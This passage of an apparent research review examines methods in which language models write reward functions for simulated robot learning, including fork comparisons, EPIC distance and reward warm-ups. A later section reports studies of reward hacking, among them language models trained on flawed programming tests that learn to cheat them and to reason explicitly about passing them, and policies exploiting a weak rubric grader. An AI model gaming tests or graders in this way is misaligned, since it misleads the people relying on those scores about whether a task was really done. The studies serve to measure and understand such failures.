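Even if none of the 30 choices had any effect, chance would produce about one 95% interval entirely above zero. One of the four could be a fluke, but chance alone would be unlikely to produce four.

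The more elaborate selection rules had no clear benefit: keeping 16 surviving candidates, selecting from all earlier rounds, and evolving rewards on two islands. This makes REvolve's good result harder to explain, because islands are its most distinctive feature. REvolve also differs from Eureka in how it describes the simulator to the model and which earlier rewards it shows, and these differences could explain the result. Its islands may still matter, though, because the test added islands to another method rather than removing them from REvolve.

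None of the 30 choices was a screening test run before training. The evidence on those tests is therefore limited to the original papers, CARD's result and the expert-against-random check, which rejected nothing. In one small comparison, searches with and without that check had the same average score.

### Many candidates at once or many rounds of revision

A search with a fixed number of candidates can be wide, with many candidates per round, or deep, with many rounds of revision. If the model generates all the candidates in one round, it receives no feedback on how its rewards performed.

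With a total of 16 candidates, changing how many Eureka generated per round made little difference on seven of the ten Meta-World tasks. On three of the harder tasks (opening a drawer, inserting a peg, and picking up and placing an object), a single round of 16 did worst and more rounds helped. The pattern was reversed for pushing an object, but the difference was within the variation between seeds.

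With 80 candidates, feedback no longer had a visible advantage. One round of 80 scored 0.01 higher on average than five rounds of 16 (interval about 0 to 0.02). On the three tasks with the most room for improvement, the difference was 0.04 (interval −0.02 to 0.10). Starting with 40 candidates and narrowing to five gave almost the same result as starting with five and widening to 40.

This contrasts with the original Eureka experiment, in which 32 first attempts did worse than two rounds of 16. The two results are compatible if revision helps mainly when good candidates are scarce. A large enough first batch may already contain a reward that works, especially if a strong language model wrote it. However, the study scored each search by the best result at any point in any training run, and that score soon reaches its ceiling on easy tasks.

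Later rounds also brought diminishing returns in the main comparison. The researchers suggest this is because most rewards are weighted sums and the model mainly adjusts the weights, a task that Yang and colleagues give to a numerical optimiser.

### Does a good reward resemble the expert's?

If good rewards resembled the expert's reward, a user could check each candidate against it without training anything. Comparing their values directly would be misleading, because doubling a reward or adding potential-based shaping changes its values but not the best policy. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced EPIC distance, a measure that is unaffected by either change.

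The calculation first converts each reward R into a standard form:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here the robot moves from state s to s′ by action a, and the capital letters S, A and S′ stand for states and actions drawn at random. To see why shaping disappears, add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to R and let m be the average potential of a random state. The four parts of the formula then change by

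- γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)
- γ²m − γΦ(s′)
- Φ(s) − γm
- γm − γ²m

These add up to zero, so the standard form is the same with or without shaping. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a sample of movements and converts it into a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the correlation, so the distance doesn't depend on scale either.

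Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance between two rewards limits how much return is lost by following the best policy for one when the other is the true reward. In their experiments, the distance also predicted the success of trained policies. But the guaranteed limit is loose. For a distance D of 0.2 and a discount γ of 0.99, it is at least 16D/(1 − γ) = 320 times the typical size of the reward. If the reward always stays within its typical size, the returns of two policies can't differ by more than 200 times that size. *STARC* (2023) makes the broader criticism that the bound doesn't limit the loss relative to the total reward available, and this relative loss is usually what matters in practice.

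The BIRD paper used 1,024 movements by a competent policy to measure the distance between the reference reward and the best reward from each round of Eureka, RDA, CARD and a method originally designed for a racing game. On Meta-World, most generated rewards were about 0.2 from the reference, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.92, while random rewards were 0.65 away. On MuJoCo, the generated rewards were 0.3 to 0.45 away and the random ones 0.74.

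The generated rewards thus resembled the experts' from the start, but revision didn't bring them closer. Over five rounds on Meta-World, their distance from the expert rewards fell significantly in one of 40 combinations of method and task and rose in ten. Closeness did not predict how well the policy performed. The correlation between distance and benchmark score was −0.08 on Meta-World and +0.08 on MuJoCo, although correlations on individual tasks reached −0.4 and +0.4.

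One reason may be that nearly all the rewards were about equally close to the reference reward, so differences in distance could explain little of the difference in performance. EPIC might still separate a sensible reward from a nonsensical one. Another possible reason is that the sample came from a policy that could already do the task. Two rewards that agree when a gripper is pulling a drawer open can still disagree when the arm is moving aimlessly half a metre away, as it does early in training. In any case, a user with a new task has no reference reward to compare with.

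### Two simple recipes

The researchers then tried to build a better method from simple parts. They started from RDA and tested 24 configurations, mostly changing one design choice or a linked group of choices at a time, on four Meta-World tasks. The last configuration, ERA-U, adds five things to RDA:

- The model describes the idea behind each reward before writing the code.
- Each training run keeps the policy that earned the most under its own reward.
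- The vision-language judge gives a score on a continuous scale, and does so twice.
- The judge sees numerical data about the robot's state as well as images.
- A new reward replaces the current best only if it beats it.

ERA-U never uses the benchmark score during the search. ERA-S is identical except that it ranks candidates by the reference reward, or by recorded success on Meta-World.

On the four development tasks, ERA-U's success rate was 0.21 higher than RDA's (interval 0.11 to 0.32). The best of 24 configurations will tend to look better than it is, so the other tasks are a fairer test. To combine results from all 21 tasks, the researchers compared every run of one method with every run of another on the same task and turned the wins into ratings. ERA-S ranked first and ERA-U second, even when the researchers left out every task they had used during development. ERA-S was clearly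 ahead of REvolve, and ERA-U was clearly ahead of RDA.

Every method solved one task perfectly. Of the other 20 tasks, ERA-S had the highest average on nine, ERA-U on three, and the two tied on one. An older method was best on the remaining seven.

It is also unclear which of the five additions produced the improvement. The configuration just before ERA-U was only 0.01 better than RDA. The final step added selection of the best policy during training, but it also removed early stopping and raised the training from 13.5 million steps to 40 million. The comparison between methods is fair because RDA also had the full 40 training runs, but the increase in the advantage over RDA from 0.01 to 0.21 can't be attributed to one change.

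RDA and both ERA recipes also start each new policy from the best one so far, while the other methods start from scratch. The total amount of training is the same, but a policy in the fifth round can build on up to five million training steps instead of one million. A high score for RDA or ERA therefore doesn't show that the final reward function could train a policy from scratch. This matters mainly to people who want to reuse the reward function, rather than those who only want a working policy.

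### One writer and a deliberately modest learner

All of these comparisons were run in simulation, with a single model writing the rewards. A weaker model would write more broken or misguided rewards, so filters would have more to remove. The language models may also have seen the benchmarks in training. Some high-scoring policies moved in ways that the human raters found unnatural, so a higher score does not always mean better behaviour.

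The choice of learner also affects the results. The Meta-World and MuJoCo experiments used a deliberately modest learner, PPO with a standard library's default settings, because a stronger one solves several of the Meta-World tasks with almost any reasonable reward. This makes differences between rewards easier to measure, but also larger than some users would see. Someone with a better learner and an easy task may gain little from any of these filters.

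## Ranking rewards from the same checkpoint: the effect of policy competence

The reward that helps a policy most may change as the policy improves. A robot arm learning to open a drawer first needs a reward for approaching the handle, and once it can pull the drawer halfway, it needs a reward for opening it fully. Most of the searches described so far can't detect this change because they train each candidate's policy from scratch and compare only the results.

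*RHyVE*, by Feiyu Wu and colleagues, tests whether policy competence affects reward rankings by pausing training at several points and comparing three rewards on identical copies of the learner. On a drawer-opening task, the comparison gave no reliable winners at the first point, some at the next two, and none at the last. One complication is that, in older experiments, more capable policies were often better at exploiting a faulty reward.

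### Why a comparison fails when the policy is weak

Suppose two reward functions for a drawer task are identical until the drawer moves. After that, one rewards how far the drawer is open and the other rewards any movement of the drawer, in or out. As long as the drawer stays shut, both give the same reward at every step, so training on either produces the same policy apart from random variation.

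If the policy moves the drawer in only one attempt in a thousand, there is an 18% chance that the drawer moves at least once in 200 attempts. Once the policy moves the drawer in a fifth of its attempts, the rewards will differ on about 40 of the 200.

The benchmark score can hide differences between rewards as well. A sparse reward and a dense one train different behaviour from the start, but if only an open drawer counts as success, an arm that has learned to reach the handle scores zero, the same as one that still moves at random. A graded score, such as the distance between gripper and handle, would measure this progress, but it might favour rewards that teach only reaching.

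The policy doesn't have to be competent at the start of a comparison if it can become competent during it. In the grid-world audit by Wang and colleagues, 500-episode trial runs starting from untrained policies were enough to identify a working reward for DoorKey-8×8, presumably because some policies were solving the puzzle by the end.

### Training copies of one checkpoint

A checkpoint z contains the policy, the value estimates (the learner's predictions of future reward) and the state of the optimiser. The fork comparison in *RHyVE* works as follows:

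1. Make one copy of z for each candidate reward h.
2. Train each copy for L updates on its own candidate.
3. Score all the resulting policies with the same benchmark measure.

In simplified notation, the score of a candidate is

J(h) = score(train(z, h, L))

The candidate with the highest J wins, and the margin is its lead over the runner-up:

m = J(winner) − J(runner-up)

All copies share the same history, so no candidate can win through a luckier start to training. But a copy that switches to a different reward is at a disadvantage, because the value estimates in z predict the reward the learner has received so far, and the copy has to relearn them. The result of a short fork therefore depends on how much the switch slows learning as well as on how useful the reward is. The paper doesn't state which reward trained the policy up to each checkpoint, so it is unclear which candidates had this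 disadvantage.

Comparing K candidates at M checkpoints, with L updates per fork, takes M × K × L updates. Three candidates, four checkpoints and forks of 200 updates therefore take 2,400 updates, more than the 2,000 needed to reach the last checkpoint in the experiment. Running each comparison four times takes 9,600.

Repeats are necessary because a single winner may be due to luck. Wu and colleagues regard a comparison as informative if it meets two conditions:

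- The same candidate wins in at least 75% of the repeats.
- The lower end of the 95% interval for the margin is above 0.01.

The first condition is weak by itself. All the agreement figures in the paper are multiples of 25%, so there were probably four repeats. If three equally good candidates win at random, at least three of four repeats will agree a third of the time, though all four will agree only about 4% of the time.

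The second condition also has a weakness. The winner's margin over the runner-up can't be negative, and noise alone will make it positive even when the candidates are equally good. Neither condition would be convincing without the other.

### Three drawer rewards at four points in training

The main test uses FrankaCabinet, the Isaac Gym task in which a robot arm opens a cabinet drawer. The three candidates are structured rewards prepared for the experiment, not written by a language model. One is a dense reward meant to get learning started, another stays close to the real task, and the third is an alternative for later in training.

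The paper's table identifies the candidates only by code numbers, shown here as A, B and C. A is probably the dense starter reward, which the paper says sometimes wins at early checkpoints. Each cell gives the most frequent winner, the share of repeats it won and the average margin. A tick marks an informative comparison.

| Checkpoint | 50 updates | 100 updates | 200 updates | 400 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
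| 500 | A, 75%, 0.000 | A, 50%, 0.000 | A, 50%, 0.001 | A, 50%, 0.016 |
| 1000 | B, 100%, 0.014 | C, 50%, 0.008 | C, 100%, 0.092 ✓ | C, 100%, 0.088 ✓ |
| 1500 | B, 75%, 0.051 ✓ | B, 100%, 0.056 ✓ | C, 50%, 0.025 | C, 100%, 0.094 ✓ |
| 2000 | B, 50%, 0.042 | B, 50%, 0.017 | C, 50%, 0.003 | C, 100%, 0.044 |

At checkpoint 500 no comparison is informative, and the margins for the three shorter forks are close to zero, as one would expect if the policy hardly ever reaches the drawer. At 1000 only the two longer forks are informative, which makes sense because a longer fork gives the policy more time to reach the states where the rewards differ. At 1500 three of the four lengths are informative.

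The last row doesn't fit this pattern. If comparisons became reliable after a certain amount of training, those at 2000 should be at least as good as those at 1500, but none of them passes. The policy may have become good enough to improve under any of the three rewards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* points out that a strong learner has a similar effect on some Meta-World tasks. But that explanation seems unlikely here, because success on FrankaCabinet stayed low in most of the paper's experiments.

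Instability is a more plausible reason, because policies on this task often peaked and then got worse. The policy at checkpoint 2000 may therefore have been less competent than the one at 1500. If so, the row would contradict a threshold in training time but not one in competence. The table doesn't show how well the policy was performing, so it can't settle this. Instability would also make the margins vary more. At 2000, C won every repeat of the longest fork, by 0.044 on average, so that comparison must have failed because its margin was too uncertain.

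The winner also depends on how long the forks run. From checkpoint 1000 onward, C is the most frequent winner after 200 and 400 updates at all three checkpoints, while B wins after 50 updates at all three and after 100 updates at two. At checkpoint 1500, both results pass the test, with B reliably better after 50 or 100 updates and C reliably better after 400. This may be because B brings quicker but smaller gains than C, or because C requires more relearning of the value estimates. The longer forks are probably a better guide for someone who plans to train for another thousand updates.

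The grid shows that rankings at 500 are unreliable, but it doesn't show that the dense reward was better early on, because A never wins an informative comparison. The results therefore support only part of the interpretation by Wu and colleagues, who argue that a dense reward can be right for a weak policy and wrong later, which would justify a warm-up under the dense reward. The evidence for a warm-up has to come from full training runs.

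### Balancing a ball

In the second task, BallBalance, a table must tilt to keep a ball on top. The three candidates are again structured rewards: S mainly rewards the right speed, P combines position and speed, and D uses only distance. Scores go up to 499, so the margins are numerically much larger than before.

| Checkpoint | 50 updates | 100 updates | 200 updates | 400 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
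| 30 | S, 75%, 54 ✓ | S, 75%, 53 | S, 50%, 40 | S, 75%, 26 ✓ |
| 100 | S, 50%, 30 | S, 50%, 19 | S, 50%, 26 | S, 50%, 26 |
| 300 | D, 50%, 17 | P, 75%, 37 ✓ | P, 75%, 46 ✓ | P, 50%, 31 |
| 500 | D, 75%, 23 ✓ | D, 75%, 19 ✓ | P, 50%, 8 | P, 50%, 17 |

Here the earliest checkpoint has two informative comparisons and the next one has none, which again contradicts a simple threshold. The individual results are also much weaker than on the drawer task. Seven of the 16 comparisons reach 75% agreement, compared with about five expected if winners were random, and none reaches 100%. On the drawer task, six comparisons reached 100%, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. A minimum margin of 0.01 is also negligible on a scale that goes up to 499.

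The change over time may still be real, because S is the most frequent winner in all eight comparisons at the first two checkpoints and in none of the later ones. But it would make no practical difference to the peak score, because every full training method that Wu and colleagues compared on this task reached 499, with or without a warm-up.

FrankaCubeStack, a cube-stacking task, is at the other extreme. The best of three training methods reached an average peak score of only 0.003 on it. If no available reward ever makes the policy competent, waiting for a better checkpoint won't help, and the user needs new candidate rewards or a longer training run.

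### Choosing from a larger pool

Three candidates are far fewer than the 80 in a Eureka search, so Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison with pools of three, five and ten on FrankaCabinet and on CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart). The table shows how often the best candidate came first in the fork ranking and how often it came in the top three. It also shows the correlation between the whole fork ranking and the reference ranking and, in the last column, the extra computing time.

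| Task | Candidates | Best one picked | Best one in top three | Rank correlation | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrankaCabinet | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1,732 |
| FrankaCabinet | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 2,909 |
| FrankaCabinet | 10 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 5,850 |
| CartPole | 3 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 60 |
| CartPole | 5 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 100 |
| CartPole | 10 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 201 |

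The time grows almost exactly in proportion to the number of candidates, at about 580 seconds each on FrankaCabinet, as the formula predicts. Accuracy at picking the best candidate falls from 1.00 with five candidates to 0.50 with ten. Random choice among ten would be right a tenth of the time, so the forks still provided useful information. However, every success rate in the table is 0, 0.5 or 1, which suggests that each comes from a handful of comparisons, so one or two misses could account for the drop.

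With ten candidates on FrankaCabinet, the overall ranking was still nearly right, and the top three always included the best candidate. In a larger pool, the best few rewards are likely to be close together, so small errors can change the winner. Fork comparisons may therefore work better for making a shortlist than for the final choice. On CartPole, however, even the shortlist missed the best candidate half the time with pools of five and ten.

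### When more capable policies do worse

So far, greater competence has mostly helped, because it exposes differences between rewards. But it can also turn a harmless fault in a reward into a serious one. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained policies on nine deliberately faulty rewards in four simulated environments, then judged the policies by a true reward that represented what the designer wanted. They made policies more capable mainly by using larger neural networks, with 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest one.

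| Environment | Fault in the training reward | True reward fell | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Road traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Road traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Road traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | No | No |
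| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid (video game) | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Added penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Blood glucose | Health risk in place of treatment cost | Yes | No |

In five of the nine cases, larger networks collected more of the training reward and less of the true reward. This happened with four of the five rewards that measured the wrong thing, but only one of the four with wrong weights. Nine hand-picked cases are too few to establish a rule, but the difference suggests checking the terms of a generated reward before tuning its weights.

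Four of the five drops were sudden. In one traffic example, the policy controls cars that join a highway from a ramp, and the training reward is the average speed of all vehicles. Smaller networks learned to merge the cars, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Above a certain size, the networks learned to stop the cars on the ramp. The many cars on the highway drove faster, so the average speed rose, but so did the commuting time, because the cars on the ramp never arrived. The results for smaller networks showed no sign of this change.

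Pan and colleagues also varied capability in other ways, each in one environment. In the traffic task, finer control over acceleration left the training reward about the same but lowered the true reward. More testing for infections, which gave the epidemic policy better information, lowered the true reward slightly. In Riverraid, with a training reward that put too little weight on smooth movement, larger networks did not lower the true reward, but with longer training it first rose along with the training reward and then fell.

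Greater capability doesn't always make a faulty reward more harmful. When the Riverraid reward encouraged the plane to survive while shooting as little as possible, larger networks flew more skilfully, survived longer and scored more points in the actual game. The fault didn't matter much because surviving longer helped with both the reward and the game score.

### Later tests of the same effect

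Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reused three of these environments. They started from a base policy that behaves reasonably, such as one that imitates human drivers. The faulty reward and the true reward are correlated in the situations this policy encounters, but the correlation broke down when the researchers trained a new policy on the faulty reward alone. The table shows the true reward, where numbers closer to zero are better. The fourth column shows the true reward when a penalty kept the policy close to the situations and actions of the base policy.

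| Environment | Base policy | Faulty reward | Faulty reward with penalty | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

Training with the same faulty rewards that made policies much worse could improve on the base policy when it stayed in familiar situations. These figures use the best of several penalty strengths, so they are somewhat optimistic. A penalty that compared only the policies' actions, and not the situations they reached, failed to improve on the base policy in the epidemic and glucose tasks. Small changes in insulin doses, for example, can add up to very different glucose levels.

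Laidlaw and colleagues also proved a limit on the damage. Let r be the correlation between the faulty and true rewards under the base policy, and measure gains over that policy in standard deviations. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [gain in faulty reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Here χ² measures how far the new policy's situations and actions differ from those of the base policy. If the new policy does only a fraction q of what the base policy did, in the same relative proportions, χ² is 1/q − 1. If r is 0.8 and q is 0.5, the term to subtract is 0.6, so the true reward must improve once the faulty reward has risen by more than 0.6 standard deviations. With q = 0.01, the term is about 6, so a rise in the faulty reward guarantees less when the policy specialises in things the base policy rarely did.

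Newer experiments on language models show the effect of training time more clearly than the effect of model size. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained models on programming problems with flawed tests that a program could cheat. In their main run, the score on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 after about 100 steps and then fell to 0.12, while the score on the flawed tests rose to 0.86. They also observed that larger models began to reason explicitly about the flawed tests and how to pass them.

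Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also tested whether the policy's size matters. They used a weak language model to grade medical answers during training. Of the points a policy newly earned, the share that three stronger judges all rejected rose from 39% to 65%. The pattern was about the same for policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. With a better grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend.

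Two further studies compare finished models instead of following one through training. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares closely related models and links reinforcement learning to substantially more exploitation. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) finds the reverse pattern for capability, with stronger coding models having smaller gaps between their scores on visible and hidden tests. But a weak model may fail the hidden tests because it can't build a working program, even if it isn't exploiting anything. A more capable model can often pass the visible tests and also meet the real goal, like the larger networks that flew well in Riverraid.

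### How both effects can hold

Wu and colleagues compared several rewards at different stages of one learner's training, whereas Pan and colleagues mostly kept the reward fixed and compared separate policies after full training. Their results are compatible because a more skilled policy reaches more states, some of which reveal a reward's strengths and others its faults.

One example is the reward given for any movement of the drawer. While the arm can't reach the handle, this reward looks no better or worse than one given for opening the drawer. When the arm can barely pull, both rewards probably help, since a closed drawer can only move by opening. Once the arm is skilled, it earns more by sliding the drawer back and forth than by opening it and stopping. Someone comparing rewards at the middle stage could choose this one, and further training would then ruin the policy.

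Pan and colleagues calculated the correlation between the training reward and the true reward for policies less than 1% of the way through training and for the policies with the highest training reward. The correlation was lower for the trained policies, though still high in most cases. A strong correlation in the states visited so far may therefore not hold in states visited later.

A formal result also gives reason to expect this. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a pair of rewards unhackable if no change of policy can raise the expected return under one while lowering it under the other. If every possible policy is allowed, a pair is unhackable only when both rewards rank all policies identically, apart from trivial cases such as a reward that is the same everywhere. If the set of policies is restricted, a pair can be unhackable even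 when the rewards don't rank all policies identically. A weak learner in effect chooses from a restricted set, and extra capability enlarges that set.

Repeating the fork comparison during training can still catch a faulty reward, provided that the benchmark score reflects the real goal and the harmful behaviour appears within L updates. A single comparison at checkpoint 1000 can't rule out a fault that first affects the policy's behaviour at checkpoint 5000.

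The turning point is much harder to find without a trustworthy score. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by how much their actions differed from those of a trusted policy. They measured how often a detector rated a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, where guessing gives 50%. Some detectors reached almost 90% on individual tasks, but each of them fell below 60% on at least one.

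## Two candidate pools under different deployment rules

If the most useful reward changes as a policy improves, training could start under one reward and switch to another. In *RHyVE*, Wu and colleagues tested several rules for switching, first with the structured drawer rewards and then with two pools of rewards written by a language model. A brief warm-up raised the average peak score on the drawer task from 0.211 to 0.639 with one generated pool, but only from 0.145 to 0.207 with the other. The experiments are small, and some of the paper's tables are inconsistent with one another.

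### Rules for using three rewards

A deployment rule determines which reward trains the policy at each point. Wu and colleagues compared four kinds:

- One reward trains the policy from start to finish. With the structured rewards, this is the candidate closest to the real task.
- A warm-up trains the policy on an easier, denser reward for 50 or 100 epochs, then switches permanently to the task reward. An epoch is one round of collecting experience and updating the policy.
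- A held-out schedule is a rule that the researchers chose using three seeds, then fixed and tested on five others.
- A reactive selector monitors training and decides when to change the reward, and to which candidate.

Each run has a peak score, the highest success score at any point in training, and a final score. On the drawer task, both range from 0 to 1.

### A 50-epoch warm-up on the drawer task

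The main comparison used eight seeds. The table gives the peak score for each seed, followed by the average peak and average final scores.

| Seed | One reward | Warm-up, 50 epochs | Warm-up, 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.251 | 0.033 | 0.634 |
| 123 | 0.026 | 0.505 | 0.206 |
| 456 | 0.146 | 0.602 | 0.205 |
| 789 | 0.000 | 0.180 | 0.271 |
| 999 | 0.003 | 0.655 | 0.233 |
| 1234 | 0.602 | 0.380 | 0.306 |
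| 2025 | 0.689 | 0.210 | 0.004 |
| 3031 | 0.002 | 0.546 | 0.002 |
| Average peak | 0.215 | 0.389 | 0.233 |
| Average final score | 0.022 | 0.163 | 0.089 |

On five of the eight seeds, the 50-epoch warm-up reached a higher peak than training on one reward. It helped most on seeds where training on one reward had failed almost completely, and it did worse on the two seeds where that training had gone best.

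Wu and colleagues tested the difference with a sign-flip test. If the warm-up had no effect, each seed's gain could just as easily have been a loss of the same size. Eight seeds give 2⁸ = 256 combinations of gains and losses, and the p-value is the fraction of them whose average is at least as far from zero as the observed one. It was 0.305, so a difference at least this large would arise about three times in ten if the warm-up had no effect. The data are compatible with both a substantial benefit from the warm-up and no benefit.

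The final scores differ more in relative terms. Policies trained on one reward lost about 90% of their peak score by the end of training, and those with the 50-epoch warm-up lost about 58%. This matters less to someone who saves the policy regularly and keeps the best version, as long as they have a benchmark score to identify it.

The held-out schedule's score of 0.394 comes from the same training runs as the main result, so it isn't independent confirmation. The chosen rule was the 50-epoch warm-up, and 0.394 is exactly its average over the last five seeds in the table. On those five seeds, training on one reward averaged 0.259, so the warm-up's advantage was 0.135 instead of 0.174.

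Three seeds are also very few for choosing a schedule. On the first three, the 50-epoch warm-up averaged 0.380 and the 100-epoch warm-up averaged 0.348, a small difference given how much the seeds vary. On the other five, the 100-epoch warm-up averaged only 0.163.

### Extra training and the size of the reward

Finding a schedule with fork comparisons takes extra training, so Wu and colleagues gave the same amount to the policy trained on one reward. Its average peak rose from 0.215 to 0.339, which closes about 70% of the gap to the warm-up. Part of this increase is automatic, because a run's peak can't fall, and a longer run has more chances to raise it. The final score stayed very low, at 0.019.

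If a user runs fork comparisons before choosing the warm-up, the fair comparison is between 0.389 and 0.339. A user who adopts a 50-epoch warm-up from the start doesn't need those runs, so the fair comparison is between 0.389 and 0.215.

The warm-up might also help only because the starter reward has a more suitable scale. Very large or very small reward values can make learning unstable even if the reward favours the right behaviour. To test this, Wu and colleagues rescaled the task reward to match the starter reward and trained on it from the beginning. The peak was 0.235, only slightly above the original 0.215. Continually normalising the reward during training gave 0.078, although with five seeds instead of eight.

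Training on the starter reward alone reached only 0.013, so any benefit from the starter reward must come from using it before the other one.

Wu and colleagues also report 0.013 for "late reward only" and conclude that both stages are necessary. But if the late reward is the same task reward used in the main comparison, the score should be close to 0.215, and even the five worst of those eight runs average 0.035. The label must refer to a different reward or training setup, so the result is weak evidence on whether the task reward needs a warm-up.

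### Reactive selectors

On the drawer task, all three selectors did worse than training on one reward, although a selector that responds to the policy's progress ought to do better than one that switches at a fixed time.

| Rule | Average peak | Runs with no switch | Switches per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up, 50 epochs | 0.389 | – | 1 (fixed) |
| One reward | 0.215 | all | 0 |
| Moving-average selector | 0.113 | 1 of 8 | 0.875 |
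| Latest-result selector | 0.092 | 1 of 8 | 0.875 |
| Cautious periodic selector | 0.051 | 4 of 8 | 0.5 |

The reactive selectors failed without jumping back and forth between rewards. The averages imply that the first two selectors switched exactly once in seven of their eight runs, and the cautious one switched once in four. Their schedules were therefore much like the fixed warm-up, except that the selectors chose the time and the reward themselves, and did so poorly. Wu and colleagues found that some never switched, some switched after the useful period had passed, and some chose a reward whose early lead didn't last.

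This fits the fork comparisons, which gave no reliable winner at the earliest checkpoint. A selector that must choose a reward at that stage has little evidence to use, and waiting for reliable evidence may delay the choice too long. ORSO, which also reallocates training as results come in, partly avoids the problem by training a separate policy for each candidate reward. A bad choice then wastes training time but doesn't damage the policy that was doing well.

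### Ways of changing the reward

When the reward changes, the learner's value estimates become wrong. Wu and colleagues compared three ways of handling this:

- A hard switch changes the reward and leaves everything else as it was.
- Value-based shaping adds the term γV(s′) − V(s) to the new reward, where V is the old value estimate. This has the potential-based form, so it doesn't change which behaviour is best under the new reward.
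- A reset discards the old value estimates and learns new ones from scratch, while the policy itself continues.

They tried each method at three switching times, with eight seeds each. The table gives average peak scores, with average final scores in brackets.

| Switch after | Hard switch | Value-based shaping | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 epochs | 0.185 (0.120) | 0.226 (0.089) | 0.296 (0.087) |
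| 500 epochs | 0.018 (0.015) | 0.061 (0.060) | 0.258 (0.142) |
| 1,000 epochs | 0.419 (0.078) | 0.310 (0.127) | 0.328 (0.147) |

Resetting the value estimates was the least sensitive to when the switch happened, but it made the estimates much larger. Wu and colleagues treat this as a sign of instability and recommend the hard switch as the default. The evidence for that recommendation is weak. In their summary, a hard switch after 50 epochs reaches 0.389 and a reset reaches 0.258, but the reset figures match the runs that switched after 500 epochs. When both came after 50 epochs, the reset had the higher peak.

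The first cell of the table is a bigger problem. It reports a hard switch after 50 epochs, which is the warm-up from the main comparison. The warm-up averaged 0.389 over eight seeds there but 0.185 here, which is lower than training on one reward. If the two sets of runs vary equally between seeds, the difference is about 1.8 standard errors, so it could be due to chance, or the setup may have differed in some unreported way. In either case, the main benefit of the warm-up did not reappear when the researchers reran what seems to be the same schedule.

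### Switching before any comparison is reliable

Wu and colleagues present the warm-up as an application of their fork comparisons, but those comparisons could not have identified 50 epochs, the recommended point, as the right time to switch rewards. Under their procedure, a user finds the checkpoints where comparisons are reliable, and switches rewards if an early winner later loses to another candidate. The earliest checkpoint they tested is numbered 500, and no comparison there was reliable. The first reliable ones came at 1000.

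This assumes that the checkpoint numbers are epochs. If they count smaller updates, with 20 or more per epoch, 50 epochs would correspond to checkpoint 1,000 or later and the problem would disappear. That seems unlikely, because the experiment on switching methods uses 500 and 1,000 as epoch numbers and labels a switch at 50 "immature". It also labels 500 the "sweet spot", although hard switches did worst there.

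A warm-up this short could help for a simpler reason. It may teach the arm to approach the drawer, after which the task reward can guide further learning. A user could find such a schedule by trying a few switching times in full training runs, without any fork comparisons.

### How much the timing matters with hand-written rewards

Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, studied timing more broadly. They divided hand-written rewards into terms for completing the task and terms for how the robot should behave, such as moving smoothly, and combined them as

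reward = (1 − w) × task terms + w × behaviour terms

Training starts with w = 0 and later raises it to a target value. On four simulated robot-arm tasks with a target of 0.25, this gave an average success rate of 97.6%, compared with 62.1% when training used the full reward from the beginning. A penalty for jerky movement discourages the random movements through which an untrained policy discovers the task, so it does less harm once the policy has learned what to do. With a target of 0.75, both approaches had success rates near zero.

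The switching time mattered little as long as the first stage was long enough. On a subset of five tasks, switching after 500,000 steps, after 1,000,000 steps or by any of three automatic triggers gave similar results. Switching after 250,000 steps did worse but still beat using the full reward throughout. Changing the reward gradually was slightly better than changing it at once. Resetting the networks made training unstable for a while, but performance recovered to a similar level. This last test covered only two tasks with two seeds each.

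Switching may have been easier here because the second reward includes the first, so the policy never has to abandon what it was learning. The learning algorithms, SAC and TD3, also store past experience and can learn from it repeatedly, whereas PPO learns only from recent experience and has to collect new data when the reward changes. Freitag and colleagues stored the task and behaviour terms separately, so they could recalculate the reward for old experience whenever w changed.

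Their automatic triggers shared a fault with the reactive selectors. Two of them switched only when a fixed threshold was reached, which never happened on a task with a swimming fish. An earlier version of the work, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (2024), also used a fixed threshold, and the results depended heavily on its value. In some environments, policies that had succeeded in the first stage got worse after the switch. In the newer version, the preferred trigger switches once the task reward stops improving, provided that the reward is at least 1.5 times what a random policy collected. This avoids setting a separate target for each task.

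### Two pools written by a language model

For the drawer task, Wu and colleagues had a language model write 105 candidate rewards, using several prompts and sampling temperatures. All 105 parsed as code and 90.5% ran. The model also wrote 108 candidates for each of two balancing tasks, and 78.7% ran for balancing a ball and 97.2% for balancing a pole on a cart. The same generation process can produce very different failure rates on different tasks, even before policy training begins.

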